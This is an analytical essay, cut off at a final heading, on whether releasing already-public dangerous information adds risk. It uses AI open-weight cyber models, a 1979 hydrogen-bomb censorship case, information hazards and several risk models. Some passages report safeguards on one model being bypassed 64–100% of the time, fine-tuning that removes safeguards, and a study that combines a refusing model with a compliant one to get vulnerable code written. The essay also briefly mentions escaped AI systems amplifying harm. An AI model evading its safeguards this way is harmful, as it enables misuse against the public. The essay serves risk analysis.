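# Is the information already out? How much one more release adds to the risk

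## What is being claimed when someone says the information is already out?

The already-public claim is the argument that releasing something dangerous adds little or no harm, because people who want it can get the same thing elsewhere. Scientists have used it to defend publishing work on pathogens, and security researchers have used it to defend publishing software flaws. Enthusiasts for sending radio messages to other stars also use it, as do companies that release powerful AI models for anyone to download. Opponents of secrecy use it to argue that withholding one more copy of something already public protects nobody.

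A dispute of this kind ran through the second half of 2026. In April the American company Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find flaws in software and build complete attacks on them without human guidance. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. In August the Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, which had strong abilities in the same area, and promised to publish its weights, the files that let anyone run and alter a model on their own machines. The news item *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai first spent two weeks on safety evaluation with security partners. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai also conceded it could not control what people did to the weights afterwards.

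In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the model for Anthropic. Simple techniques got round its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated attacks. They concluded that the lax safeguards significantly increased what malicious actors could do, though they acknowledged that defenders could use the model too. Anthropic sells a competing product, which is a reason to treat their conclusion with some care. But a US government testing centre had also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations.

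Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, saw it differently. More than a month after the weights came out, he found little public evidence that much had changed. He thought that even if Mythos itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more incidents but no step change. In Lambert (2026), *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, he still largely stood by this view but was nervous about it, as a wave of critical flaws had since come to light. That same month another Chinese company, Moonshot, introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and planned to publish its weights too. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quoted the company as saying it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot had removed hacking-related material from the training data.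 The model scored 81.0% on the company's cyber test, which was below the 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions but still above its predecessor's score.

Much of this disagreement is about what to compare a release with. Fasano and colleagues had in mind a world in which the only models this good at hacking had working safeguards. Moonshot's baseline was the strongest ability anyone had already built, which by October included GLM-5.3's.

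### The argument and its three versions

Set out in steps, the already-public claim runs like this:

1. The people who might misuse the thing can already get it, or can get something that serves their purpose equally well.
2. A release does harm only so far as it lets someone do damage that they could not otherwise have done.
3. So this release does little or no harm.

Many speakers then conclude that nobody should blame the releaser, which requires a moral premise they seldom state. Step 1 is a factual claim, and its truth depends heavily on what "can already get" means, since a file on a popular website and a result in an obscure thesis are both public in some sense. Step 2 specifies that the comparison is between the world with this release and the world without it, although it sounds like a truism. It leaves open how dangerous the information is in either world.

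The claim is also different from the argument that a release does more good than harm. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a help to defenders and offered to scan open-source software for bugs, and Moonshot argued that open models let more organisations inspect their own code. Such benefits could justify releasing something wholly new, while the already-public claim could succeed even if the release had no benefits.

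People make the claim in three versions, and they often slide from one to another.

"It is public now" is a claim about the present, and it is the easiest of the three versions to check because one can look for the information. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives a standard example, in which a downloadable language model can produce accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information can be found on the internet. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) applied the same reasoning to the company's own model, Inkling. The company ran internal tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and retrained the model to bring out its most dangerous capabilities. It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.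 It also called such a finding "important but not sufficient", because a model no more capable than its rivals might still be easier to use or customise.

"It will soon be public anyway" is a forecast, and it concedes that the thing is not public yet. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only four to seven months on cyber capability. If a forecast like this is right, an early release moves a date forward. The added harm is the extra damage per month multiplied by the number of months gained, which may be small or very large. Anthropic accepted the forecast for Mythos, but held the model back so that defenders could use the time before the ability spread. A little over four months passed between the announcement of Mythos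 and the launch of GLM-5.3.

"Someone else would release it if I did not" is a prediction about another party's choice. Hedlin argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority because it would otherwise cede the field to China. This is a stronger form of the claim than usual, because it holds that the rival's release would be worse than one's own and that one's own might displace it. But the other party's choice may depend on what it expects one to do. Two laboratories could each hold a dangerous result and each publish because the other was about to. Both predictions would be correct, but neither laboratory would have needed to publish if it had known the other was holding back.

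Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, shows how similar the versions of this claim can be. He argues against restricting the best closed models on the ground that attackers "already have access to powerful AI cyber capabilities", and supports this by noting that open-weight models are only a few months behind. That lag is good evidence that attackers will soon have today's best capability. It shows that they have it now only if the capability of a few months ago is just as useful to them, which may be true but needs separate evidence.

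### Baseline, marginal risk and absolute risk

Here, a release means making information, a tool, a signal or a model available to people who cannot be made to give it back. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, many of them nominated by governments, uses "model release" more broadly, for any way of making a trained model available to others. That would include a hosted service that the developer can switch off.

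The baseline is what one compares a release with, such as the internet alone or the models that people can already download. Marginal risk is the risk that the release adds to that baseline. In 2024 the US telecommunications agency, NTIA, defined it for AI models as the additional risk that widely available weights introduce compared with closed models or other technologies. Bengio and colleagues define it as the extent to which releasing or deploying a model "counterfactually increases risk" beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose. "Counterfactually" means compared with what would have happened otherwise.

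NTIA's definition sounds like the other one but has three conditions, each with a different baseline. A risk counts as marginal only if it meets all three. It must be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It must be greater than the risk from existing technology, such as search engines and smaller AI models. And it must come from future models, beyond the risk from models whose weights are already out. This demanding test suited NTIA's purpose, which was to decide whether open weights in particular needed special rules.

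The choice of baseline can determine whether a release appears to add risk. Moonshot's phrase "absolute frontier", for example, could refer to the best model of any kind or the best model already available for download. A downloadable model that only equals the best closed model would not extend the frontier in the first sense, even though it would give the ability to people whom the closed model's developer might have refused or cut off. The same release would extend the frontier a good deal in the second sense. Kapoor and colleagues add that a baseline should include existing defences as well as existing dangers. A new tool for writing fraudulent emails adds less risk if spam filters stop the emails than if it produces them faster than defenders can handle.

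Absolute risk is the total risk, whoever contributed to it. Bengio and colleagues call it "total risk", and they define risk in their glossary as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. If R₀ is the risk at the baseline and R₁ is the risk after the release, the marginal risk is R₁ − R₀ and the absolute risk is R₁. The absolute risk can be large even when the marginal risk is small.

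Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals would carry out 200 serious computer break-ins a year without help from AI. With ten equally capable models free to download, they carry out 1,000. An eleventh developer then publishes a model of the same strength, which a few criminals find more convenient, and the number rises to 1,010. The marginal risk of the eleventh model, measured against the ten already out, is 10 break-ins a year, an increase of 1%. The absolute risk is 1,010 break-ins a year, about five times what it would be if nobody had published a model. The eleventh developer can truthfully report a tiny marginal risk, and each of the other ten could now say much the same about its own model, but the eleven models together account for 810 break-ins a year.

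NTIA used marginal risk so that the government would not treat open models more harshly than equally risky alternatives. It warned against taking this to mean that distributing an unsafe model is wise just because other equally unsafe ones exist. Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases. This matters most when each company judges its model against the last one published.

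### Four settings

METI, short for messaging extraterrestrial intelligence, means deliberately sending signals, usually by radio, to other possible civilisations. A signal reveals that someone lives here and roughly where. The fear is that a hostile civilisation could misuse this information, though nobody knows whether one exists. Nothing can overtake a radio signal once it has left. Defenders of METI reply that Earth's broadcasts and radars have already revealed the planet.

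Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger properties. The controversial ones could make a pathogen more dangerous, for instance by helping a virus spread between mammals. The scientists release a method or a genetic sequence, which a state weapons programme, a terrorist group or one trained person might use. A journal that retracts the paper cannot retrieve the copies or undo what readers have learned.

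A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and an exploit is working code that uses it. Lambert describes how the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who merely visited it. The vulnerability was in the browser, and the website contained the exploit. Criminals and government hackers both read published reports of such flaws. Nobody can make them forget what they have read, but the software's maker can issue a fix, and a computer that has installed it no longer has that flaw.

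An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and alter because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Fraudsters, hackers or people trying to make weapons can remove its safeguards by training it further. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can watch for misuse and block it. Websites can take down an open-weight model's files, and Bengio and colleagues think that this hinders many casual users, but it does not stop a determined person who finds another copy. NTIA notes that the French company Mistral published one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

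A model also differs from a scientific paper or a bug report because it does part of the work. Someone who gets an exploit from GLM-5.3 doesn't need to understand it. So a model can change what its user can do even if every fact in its answer is already on the internet.

### What depends on the claim

People use the claim that information is already public both to justify releases and to argue that withholding is pointless. Thinking Machines Lab relied on a careful form of it when it published Inkling's weights. Saxe uses it to argue against withholding. He reasons that attackers have capable tools in any case, so he wants defenders to have the best closed models, with monitoring for abuse, and American companies to release open-weight models more aggressively.

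Governments also have to judge whether the information is already out. In July 2026, reports suggested that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic's chief executive responded in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that protectionist bans would not address his most serious security concerns. A ban on use by American companies would also leave the model files on everyone else's computers. In October, China proposed export controls that would ban sales abroad of AI technology for generating malware and restrict those of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. Export controls can keep a capability from foreign buyers only if those buyers cannot get an equivalent elsewhere.

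The evidence also tends to arrive late. NTIA observed that most research on what AI models can do covers models that are already out, so the findings that would justify holding a model back may appear only after its release, when nobody can reverse it. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies of how people might misuse open models and judged the risk analysis incomplete in six. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but is insufficient on its own to show that open models had increased the risk. The gaps in those studies don't show that the increase was zero, either.

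## When does information count as public?

Information can be public to different degrees. Even when nobody is keeping a fact secret, most of the people who would misuse it may be unable to. They may not know that it exists, where to look for it, or whether to believe it. People who argue that information is already public tend to overlook these obstacles, because they treat it as either out or not out.

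| How public it is | What a release adds by bringing it this far | What a would-be user still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be possible | Assurance that the attempt is not hopeless | A method |
| Scattered across sources | Parts of the method that would otherwise take original research | A way to find the parts and tell them from irrelevant or mistaken material |
| Gathered in one place | The time and judgement that searching and selecting take | Grounds for trusting the result |
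| Tested and confirmed | The trials and dead ends that a user can now skip | Practical skill |
| Usable without expertise | Access for people who could never have used the earlier versions | Materials, money and a motive |

The steps don't always happen in this order. People can confirm one part of a method before anyone has gathered the rest, and a single release can cover several rows at once. How much each step helps also depends on who takes it. Gathering scattered papers might take a librarian at a national weapons laboratory a few weeks, while an amateur might never manage it.

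### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979, *The Progressive*, a left-wing American monthly, was preparing to print Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland was a freelance writer with an economics degree, a few undergraduate science courses and no security clearance. Over about six months, he had read unclassified material, toured weapons plants with the Department of Energy's permission and interviewed people who worked there. He and his editors believed that secrecy did little for national security and kept citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons.

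The magazine sent the Department a copy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that a significant portion was "restricted data", a category in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 that covers all data on the design of nuclear weapons unless the government has declassified it. The definition makes no exception for what a private citizen works out from open sources, so lawyers call such data "born secret". The officials offered to help rewrite those passages, but the editors declined, and the government sued on 8 March.

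Judge Robert Warren set out both sides' arguments in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979). The defendants said that the article contained only data "readily available to any diligent seeker", and that other countries already had the data or could get it. A physicist at a government laboratory supported them in an affidavit, saying that any competent physicist could derive the article's contents from an encyclopedia entry.

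The government replied that the article had a core that nobody had published before. It also claimed the power to classify a compilation of public information if the compilation threatened immediate and irreparable harm, even if no single item in it was secret. It said a court should compare the practical effect of the earlier disclosures with that of the new one, and not only ask whether the facts had appeared somewhere, which amounted to a request to look at marginal risk.

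On 26 March Warren sided with the government and forbade publication of the disputed passages, which as far as he knew was the first such order in the country's history. In his findings of fact, he accepted that some of the material had appeared in "scattered public sources", but found the article more comprehensive, accurate and detailed than anything in print. He gave weight to Morland's skill in recognising which information was relevant and asking the right questions. He thought the article might give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys", though he did not think it would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, since building one takes a large industry and many specialists. He answered the objection that other countries would get the bomb sooner or later by saying that "time itself may be very important".

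Two physicists were meanwhile arguing about the same question in private letters, which Morland (2002) published in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence*. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the first atomic bomb, had given the government an affidavit. Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at the Livermore laboratory, thought officials had not shown Bethe all the relevant facts. He sent Bethe articles showing that a Soviet physicist had openly described one of the central ideas in 1976 and that Japanese researchers had understood it.

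Bethe read the articles and did not change his mind. He wrote that one gave the idea without mentioning bombs, while another mentioned bombs but didn't give the idea, and that a foreign scientist would have to be "very astute" to put the two together. Kidder answered that he and Bethe agreed about what each article contained on its own. They disagreed about how likely anyone was to collect the articles and what that person could then deduce.

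Bethe worried most about countries such as South Africa and Argentina, whose scientists were competent but might not reach the main idea on their own. He said that France, which had excellent physicists and badly wanted the weapon, had needed ten years to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, though it actually took about eight. Kidder thought that the supply of nuclear material was the only real limit on the spread of nuclear weapons, and that the illusion of secrecy distracted governments from controlling that supply. He came to believe that Bethe had conceded the argument in his last letter, a cryptic handwritten note.

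That spring a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found two government reports on weapons development on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Officials had declassified them by mistake, and the defendants said the reports had been there for several years. Both sides agreed that one report revealed all three concepts that the government had called the essential secret. Officials removed the reports, and the magazine asked Warren to lift his order.

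On 15 June Warren refused. He relied on an earlier ruling that classified information enters the public domain only when the government officially discloses it, and held that a mistaken declassification did not count. He called it "a matter of conjecture" whether foreign scientists or agents had obtained the vital data. He also rejected several recent newspaper and magazine pieces as evidence that the secret was out, because they mentioned the ideas only as speculation.

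He was right about the newspapers, since a list of guesses that includes the correct answer is much less useful than the correct answer alone. His reasoning about the library is sound only as a legal argument. A visitor could have copied the reports whether or not officials had meant to put them there, so their legal status is weak evidence of what other countries knew.

The lawsuit also made the information more public. In April a group of scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to a senator that the government's own affidavits had tacitly acknowledged that Morland's design was substantially correct. Nobody could have learned that from unclassified sources. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, described a design of his own in a letter to another senator and sent copies to several newspapers. On Saturday 15 September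 the government obtained an order barring one of them from printing it. On Sunday another, the *Madison Press Connection*, published the letter with a diagram, and on Monday the government dropped its cases.

UPI's *Government drops nuclear secrets suit* (1979) reported a Justice Department spokesman's explanation that Hansen's letter had exposed the three concepts and injured the United States by making the knowledge easier for other countries to get. He also said that the material was in the public domain and that the government would no longer fight its publication. These statements are consistent because the letter had changed the baseline over a weekend. Morland's article now added little to the risk, although in the government's view the risk itself had grown.

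The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) on 1 October, so no higher court decided in that case whether a compilation of public facts can be secret. The magazine printed the article in November. A month later Morland published corrections that drew on Hansen's letter and one of the library reports. These corrections suggest that his original account was further from "tested and confirmed" than either side had implied. According to Parker (2009), *United States v. Progressive Inc*, Warren's opinion still serves as a precedent for classification decisions.

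The magazine could fairly claim that a determined amateur had assembled the account without access to secret documents, that a second amateur had done much the same, and that the government had left a more authoritative version on a library shelf. The government could fairly reply that nobody had printed the whole account before. A professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had for years challenged his graduate students to produce a workable design, and none had succeeded. But the government's evidence showed only that publication might save a country time. Warren wrote in his opinion that the article "could possibly" help a country move faster, but in his findings he wrote that publication "will result in" direct and immediate damage, without justifying the stronger wording.

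What happened afterward doesn't settle the matter. It is disputed whether any other country has built a hydrogen bomb since 1979, and a country that failed to build one may have lacked many things other than the information in Morland's article.

### Practical obscurity

Ten years later, the US Supreme Court accepted an argument from compilation in a privacy case, *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. The FBI compiles records of arrests, charges and convictions from police forces across the country into "rap sheets" on millions of people. The Reporters Committee and a CBS News correspondent had requested the rap sheets of several brothers named Medico under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. The FBI released the dead brothers' rap sheets but withheld that of the only surviving brother.

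The correspondent could have got arrest information at local courthouses, according to The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee For Freedom of the Press*. The Court still ruled unanimously for the FBI. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that there was "a vast difference" between records someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations throughout the country and a computerised summary in one place. The case brought the term "practical obscurity" into the law on government records. Schulz, in *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, explains the term to mean that information in court records can be so hard to locate that people keep a privacy interest in not having collections of it disclosed.

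Stevens also observed that if the summaries had been freely available, nobody would have needed the Act to get them. The journalists spent ten years in court over a document whose contents were, in principle, open to anyone. This is some evidence that they valued the compiled version more than the scattered records, though they may also have been fighting for the principle. The same reasoning applies well beyond privacy law, since anyone who says that a collection adds nothing to its sources should be able to explain why people want it.

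The ruling would not have helped the government against *The Progressive*. It allowed an agency to withhold its own compilation, but it did not stop a journalist from visiting the courthouses and publishing what was there. Practical obscurity also lasts only while searching takes a lot of work. When courts put their records online, a search that used to take weeks may take seconds, even though nobody has released a new fact.

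### Telling people which fact matters

Compilation helps someone who already knows what to look for, but information can also create risk earlier, by giving someone the idea. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His types of hazard, collected in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Types of information hazards*, include data hazards and idea hazards. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without a detailed specification. For instance, knowing that a bomb is possible can be enough to start a rival programme.

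An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to especially potent ideas or data increases the risk, even if the information is already "known". There are countless conceivable ways to do harm, and most would fail, so someone looking for one that works has a long search ahead. A publication that singles out a promising candidate shortens that search, even if the underlying fact has been in every university library for decades.

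Scientists published a paper on methods for making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt recounts that media coverage of the horsepox paper spelled out its implications and efficiently spread them to people who would not have read it.

Proving that dangerous information is already public can create an attention hazard, because a list of places where it is available is also a guide to finding it. Directing attention can also distort tests of the claim, as when researchers show that a cheap AI model can find a flaw after telling it which piece of code to examine.

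However, the idea applies only to people who were held back by the search, and a state programme with full-time specialists may have finished searching long ago. Critics can also raise it against almost any public discussion of danger, including discussion that defenders need. Conspicuous secrecy also attracts attention. The government's suit made a magazine with a circulation of around 40,000 the subject of national news.

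These difficulties are acute in biology because information is increasingly a greater security concern than physical samples. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues this using three disputes over research on pathogens and toxins. It recommends that scientists anticipate hazards before starting work, consider how much the new information would help good and bad actors, and disclose it in the way that most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones.

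Their advice to think beforehand matters because a finished experiment has already shown that something can be done, and readers learn this even if a journal removes the methods from the paper. Their comparison between good and bad actors also shows that public information can be much harder for some people to use than for others. A clear summary of scattered papers might save a vaccine laboratory only a week but save a poorly trained attacker a year.

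### Skill that nobody has written down

Complete and correct instructions can still be useless to someone who lacks the skill to follow them. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes definitions by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi that distinguish explicit from tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what people can formulate "in words or symbols" and so store, copy and pass on in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has formulated this way, and perhaps nobody can. People acquire it largely by practice or by working beside someone who has it, as they do when learning to ride a bicycle.

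MacKenzie and Spinardi studied the role of tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons design in 1995, using historical records and designers' recollections, and summarised their work in The Independent. The physicists behind the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, had expected the hard part to be producing the nuclear material. Eugene Wigner even advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory, because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

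Later nuclear programmes also suggest that information alone does not replace skill. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies, and Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. Both countries also knew that the bomb worked, yet each took longer to build its first one than the United States had. Smaller budgets and shortages of material explain some of the delay, so the comparison cannot show how much of it came from missing skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi nonetheless concluded that if designers stopped work and retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense, even with the documents still in the archives.

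The importance of tacit knowledge is easy to overestimate. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists what a country needs to build nuclear weapons, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money and institutions able to manage a large construction project. None of these is knowledge, but a programme that stalls because it lacks them may look from outside as though it lacked skill.

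Skill does not have to stay tacit either. An expert can write a better manual, film the difficult step, or build a tool that performs it, such as an exploit that a novice can run.

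## Under what conditions does one more release add nothing?

A clearer manual or an easier tool can increase harm without revealing any new facts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to carry out a certain kind of attack, and that the instructions are already public but so hard to follow that only 10 of them can use them. Someone then publishes a clearer version that 30 can use. If one in 20 of the people who can use the instructions succeeds, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

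### A simple model

The calculation multiplies four quantities:

added harm = number of would-be misusers × rise in the share who can act × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm done by each success

In the example, 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 gives one additional successful attack. If each success does £10 million of damage, the release adds £10 million to the expected harm. Someone who defends the release because the information was already public is in effect claiming that the second quantity is zero, meaning that the release enables nobody new to act.

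The formula is crude. The 20 newcomers are probably less skilled than the 10 people who could follow the old instructions, and if only one in 50 of them succeeded, they would add 0.4 successes rather than 1. But the original 10 may also do better. If the clearer version doubled their chance of success to 10%, they would add another 0.5, even though all of them already had the information. The release could also increase the number of would-be misusers by giving people the idea.

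*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a longer formula of the same kind to estimate the risk that a lone attacker starts an epidemic. It multiplies the number of people with enough education and money by the shares who could succeed and would try, the chance of an epidemic, and the deaths it would cause. If future AI systems gave such people substantial practical help and nobody took countermeasures, the paper estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. The 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%. Each factor is uncertain, and multiplying them compounds the uncertainty.

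A model by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, replaces the yes-or-no question of who can act with a question about time. They write the yearly risk as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts, D is the damage from a success, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The added risk from an AI assistant is R with the assistant minus R without it. A release that merely saves time can therefore add harm, because people who would have given up now get further before they do. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model and say that some of its assumptions are false. One of these fixes the number of attempts per year, so the model would miss any attackers whom a release had newly attracted.

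The people who gain most from a release are those who can apply the information but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call this a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. A state laboratory may be too capable to fall within it, and a complete beginner may not be capable enough. The zone differs between parts of the same release. A scientific insight helps experts who had nearly reached it, working code helps people who could not have written it, and a model's weights help people who could not afford to train one.

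Showing that somebody could have managed without a release proves little about whether the release adds risk. In 2019 the AI company OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text-writing model, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published their version to demonstrate that a malicious person could easily do the same. They showed that people with their skills could rebuild it, but publishing it also gave the model to people without those skills. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend considering all wrongdoers rather than only the most capable.

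### Seven conditions

A release adds no harm if all of the following are true:

1. An existing source has the same content.
2. The existing source is in an equally usable form.
3. The people who would misuse the content know of the existing source.
4. They can switch to it cheaply.
5. The two sources are no more useful together than either is alone.
6. The harm does not grow with the number of copies or users.
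7. Nobody can withdraw the existing source.

These conditions are sufficient, but a release can add nothing even when some of them are not met. For instance, there may be no would-be misusers, or defences may stop every attempt. We also can't infer from an unmet condition how much harm to expect. If the existing source takes ten minutes longer to use than the new one, the added risk may be too small to matter.

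A new release can resemble an existing one without having the same content. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that even if two AI models have equal scores at launch, those scores do not show how much harm will follow, because users can train an open-weight model further.

A new release can add risk even if it contains the same facts as existing instructions, because it may be easier to follow. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the existing instructions take 30 days of work to follow and the new version takes 10. If a tenth of attackers would persevere for 30 days and half would persevere for 10, five times as many will now finish.

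People also have to know that the earlier source exists and what it is good for. If they don't, the new release can create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. But someone searching for a particular tool may find the older version as quickly as the newer one.

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in London, has assessed some of these conditions for AI models. In a policy brief, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, considered a company that weakens the safeguards on its model because an equally capable competitor has weaker ones, as several companies' policies allow. They listed three conditions for the total risk of misuse to stay the same:

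| Condition | What it means | Rating | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Bad actors know of the competitor's riskier model | Questionable | Its dangerous abilities may not be public knowledge |
| Low switching costs | They can move to it with little friction | Questionable | It may need more computing power or be harder to set up |
| No complementarities | Using both models gives them no additional benefit | Unlikely | The models may have different strengths |

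The ratings are judgements, each backed by a few sentences of reasoning. Williams and colleagues think switching costs are probably low in most cases, so "questionable" here means that a company shouldn't assume they are. They add that a bad actor might choose a famous model over a more capable but little-known one. Weakening the famous model's safeguards would then add risk even though a more dangerous model was already available.

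### Do people switch?

If people can easily find a substitute, removing one source should change little, and attempts to block piracy websites provide some evidence on this. Danaher, Smith and Telang (2018), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, studied UK court orders to block websites that offered pirated films and music. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *The Effectiveness of Site Blocking as an Anti-Piracy Strategy*, they compared people who had used the blocked sites with people who had not. After the courts blocked one large site, The Pirate Bay, in 2012, its users moved to other piracy sites or got round the block, and their use of legal services barely changed. After the courts blocked 19 sites at once the following year, former users increased their use of paid legal streaming by 12% on average, relative to the comparison group. A follow-up,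 *Website Blocking Revisited*, reports that total piracy also fell significantly after the 19 blocks, whereas the single block had only a small effect. The film industry's trade association partly funded the research with an unrestricted gift, though the researchers reported that it had no control over their work.

So one source among many may be redundant even though the group as a whole is not, as in the earlier invented example of eleven equally capable AI models.

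The evidence from the market for hired cyberattacks is more mixed. For a few dollars, websites known as booters will flood a target with traffic until it stops working. In December 2022 the FBI seized the domains of the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that over half of the seized sites came back under new addresses, typically within a day. The returning sites closely resembled the old ones but drew 80–90% fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%, but for six weeks at most, and a second round of seizures in May 2023 had little effect.

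Most customers evidently did not follow a site to its new address, even when the service was much the same. But the recovery in attacks suggests that enough of them found another supplier, or that the remaining customers bought more. Fear may explain some of the temporary fall, because the police had also made arrests, run fake booter sites and bought advertisements warning that the attacks were illegal. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a blog post about the study, argues that it would be a win if booters changed from casual tools for teenagers and gamers into niche services for committed criminals.

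These results may not apply directly to a new release. Someone who has lost a familiar website has a reason to look for a replacement, while someone who has never used one may not bother, so small obstacles probably deter the second person more.

### Sources that help each other

Two sources can be more useful together than separately, in which case the existing source makes the new release more dangerous. Hans Bethe recognised this possibility when he judged that only a very astute scientist would combine two articles relevant to the hydrogen bomb.

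In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired a capable AI model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that mostly did not refuse but often lacked the skill. The models they used are now long out of date. The capable model did the difficult but innocent parts of a task and the weaker model did the easy but harmful parts, so nobody had to trick the capable model into breaking its rules.

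One of their tasks was to write working software with a deliberate security flaw. The best-known pairing succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model exceeded about 3% alone. They also had single models do all the parts, to check that the pairing mattered and not just the splitting of the task. The gains varied a great deal. One weak model that already succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks reached only 31% with the same capable partner. One AI model wrote the tasks and another graded the answers, so the exact rates deserve less weight than the large jumps.

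*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) measured how much a strong, guarded model adds to what a weak, unguarded one can do alone. The strong model can add a lot only on tasks that are too hard for the weak one. As unguarded models improve, some dangerous combinations of the two will become unnecessary because the unguarded model can do the whole job. New combinations may become possible on harder tasks.

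A developer could thus find that its model and a rival's are each safe alone, and still add risk by releasing its own. Testing every pair of models would be expensive, and later releases would create new pairs.

### Accidents

A second copy of a manual doesn't add to the risk of misuse by someone who already has the first. But each additional system or laboratory adds to the risk of an accident, because each one could fail.

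If two systems each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99%. The second system almost doubles the risk, and ten such systems would raise it to about 9.6%.

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The post argues that discovering a second, equally careless laboratory obviously would not make the first one's conduct acceptable. If the risks are independent, one laboratory has about an 11% chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and two have about a 21% chance between them.

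The author concedes that real AI systems may not be independent, since developers use similar technology. If two systems shared a flaw that always made both fail or neither, and one failure was enough to do all the damage, the second system would add nothing to the 1%. But Williams and colleagues suggest that AI systems that had escaped human control might amplify one another's harmful behaviour, in which case adding their separate risks would underestimate the total.

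One more release also adds less risk when the existing risk is very high. A reader of the post invented a case in which each AI developer had an 80% chance of building a system able to kill everyone, and the first such system had a 90% chance of doing so. With two developers the chance of catastrophe was 86.4%, and a third raised it to only 89.3%. The third developer's marginal risk is small because humanity would probably be killed anyway, so it is a weak defence of the third developer.

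For harms to individual users, the risk depends on how many people are exposed. Williams and colleagues give the example of an AI model that offers dangerous health advice. If a second company's model starts giving equally dangerous advice and each model has a million users, twice as many people are at risk. If the second model only takes users from the first, the total stays about the same.

### When a release only moves a date

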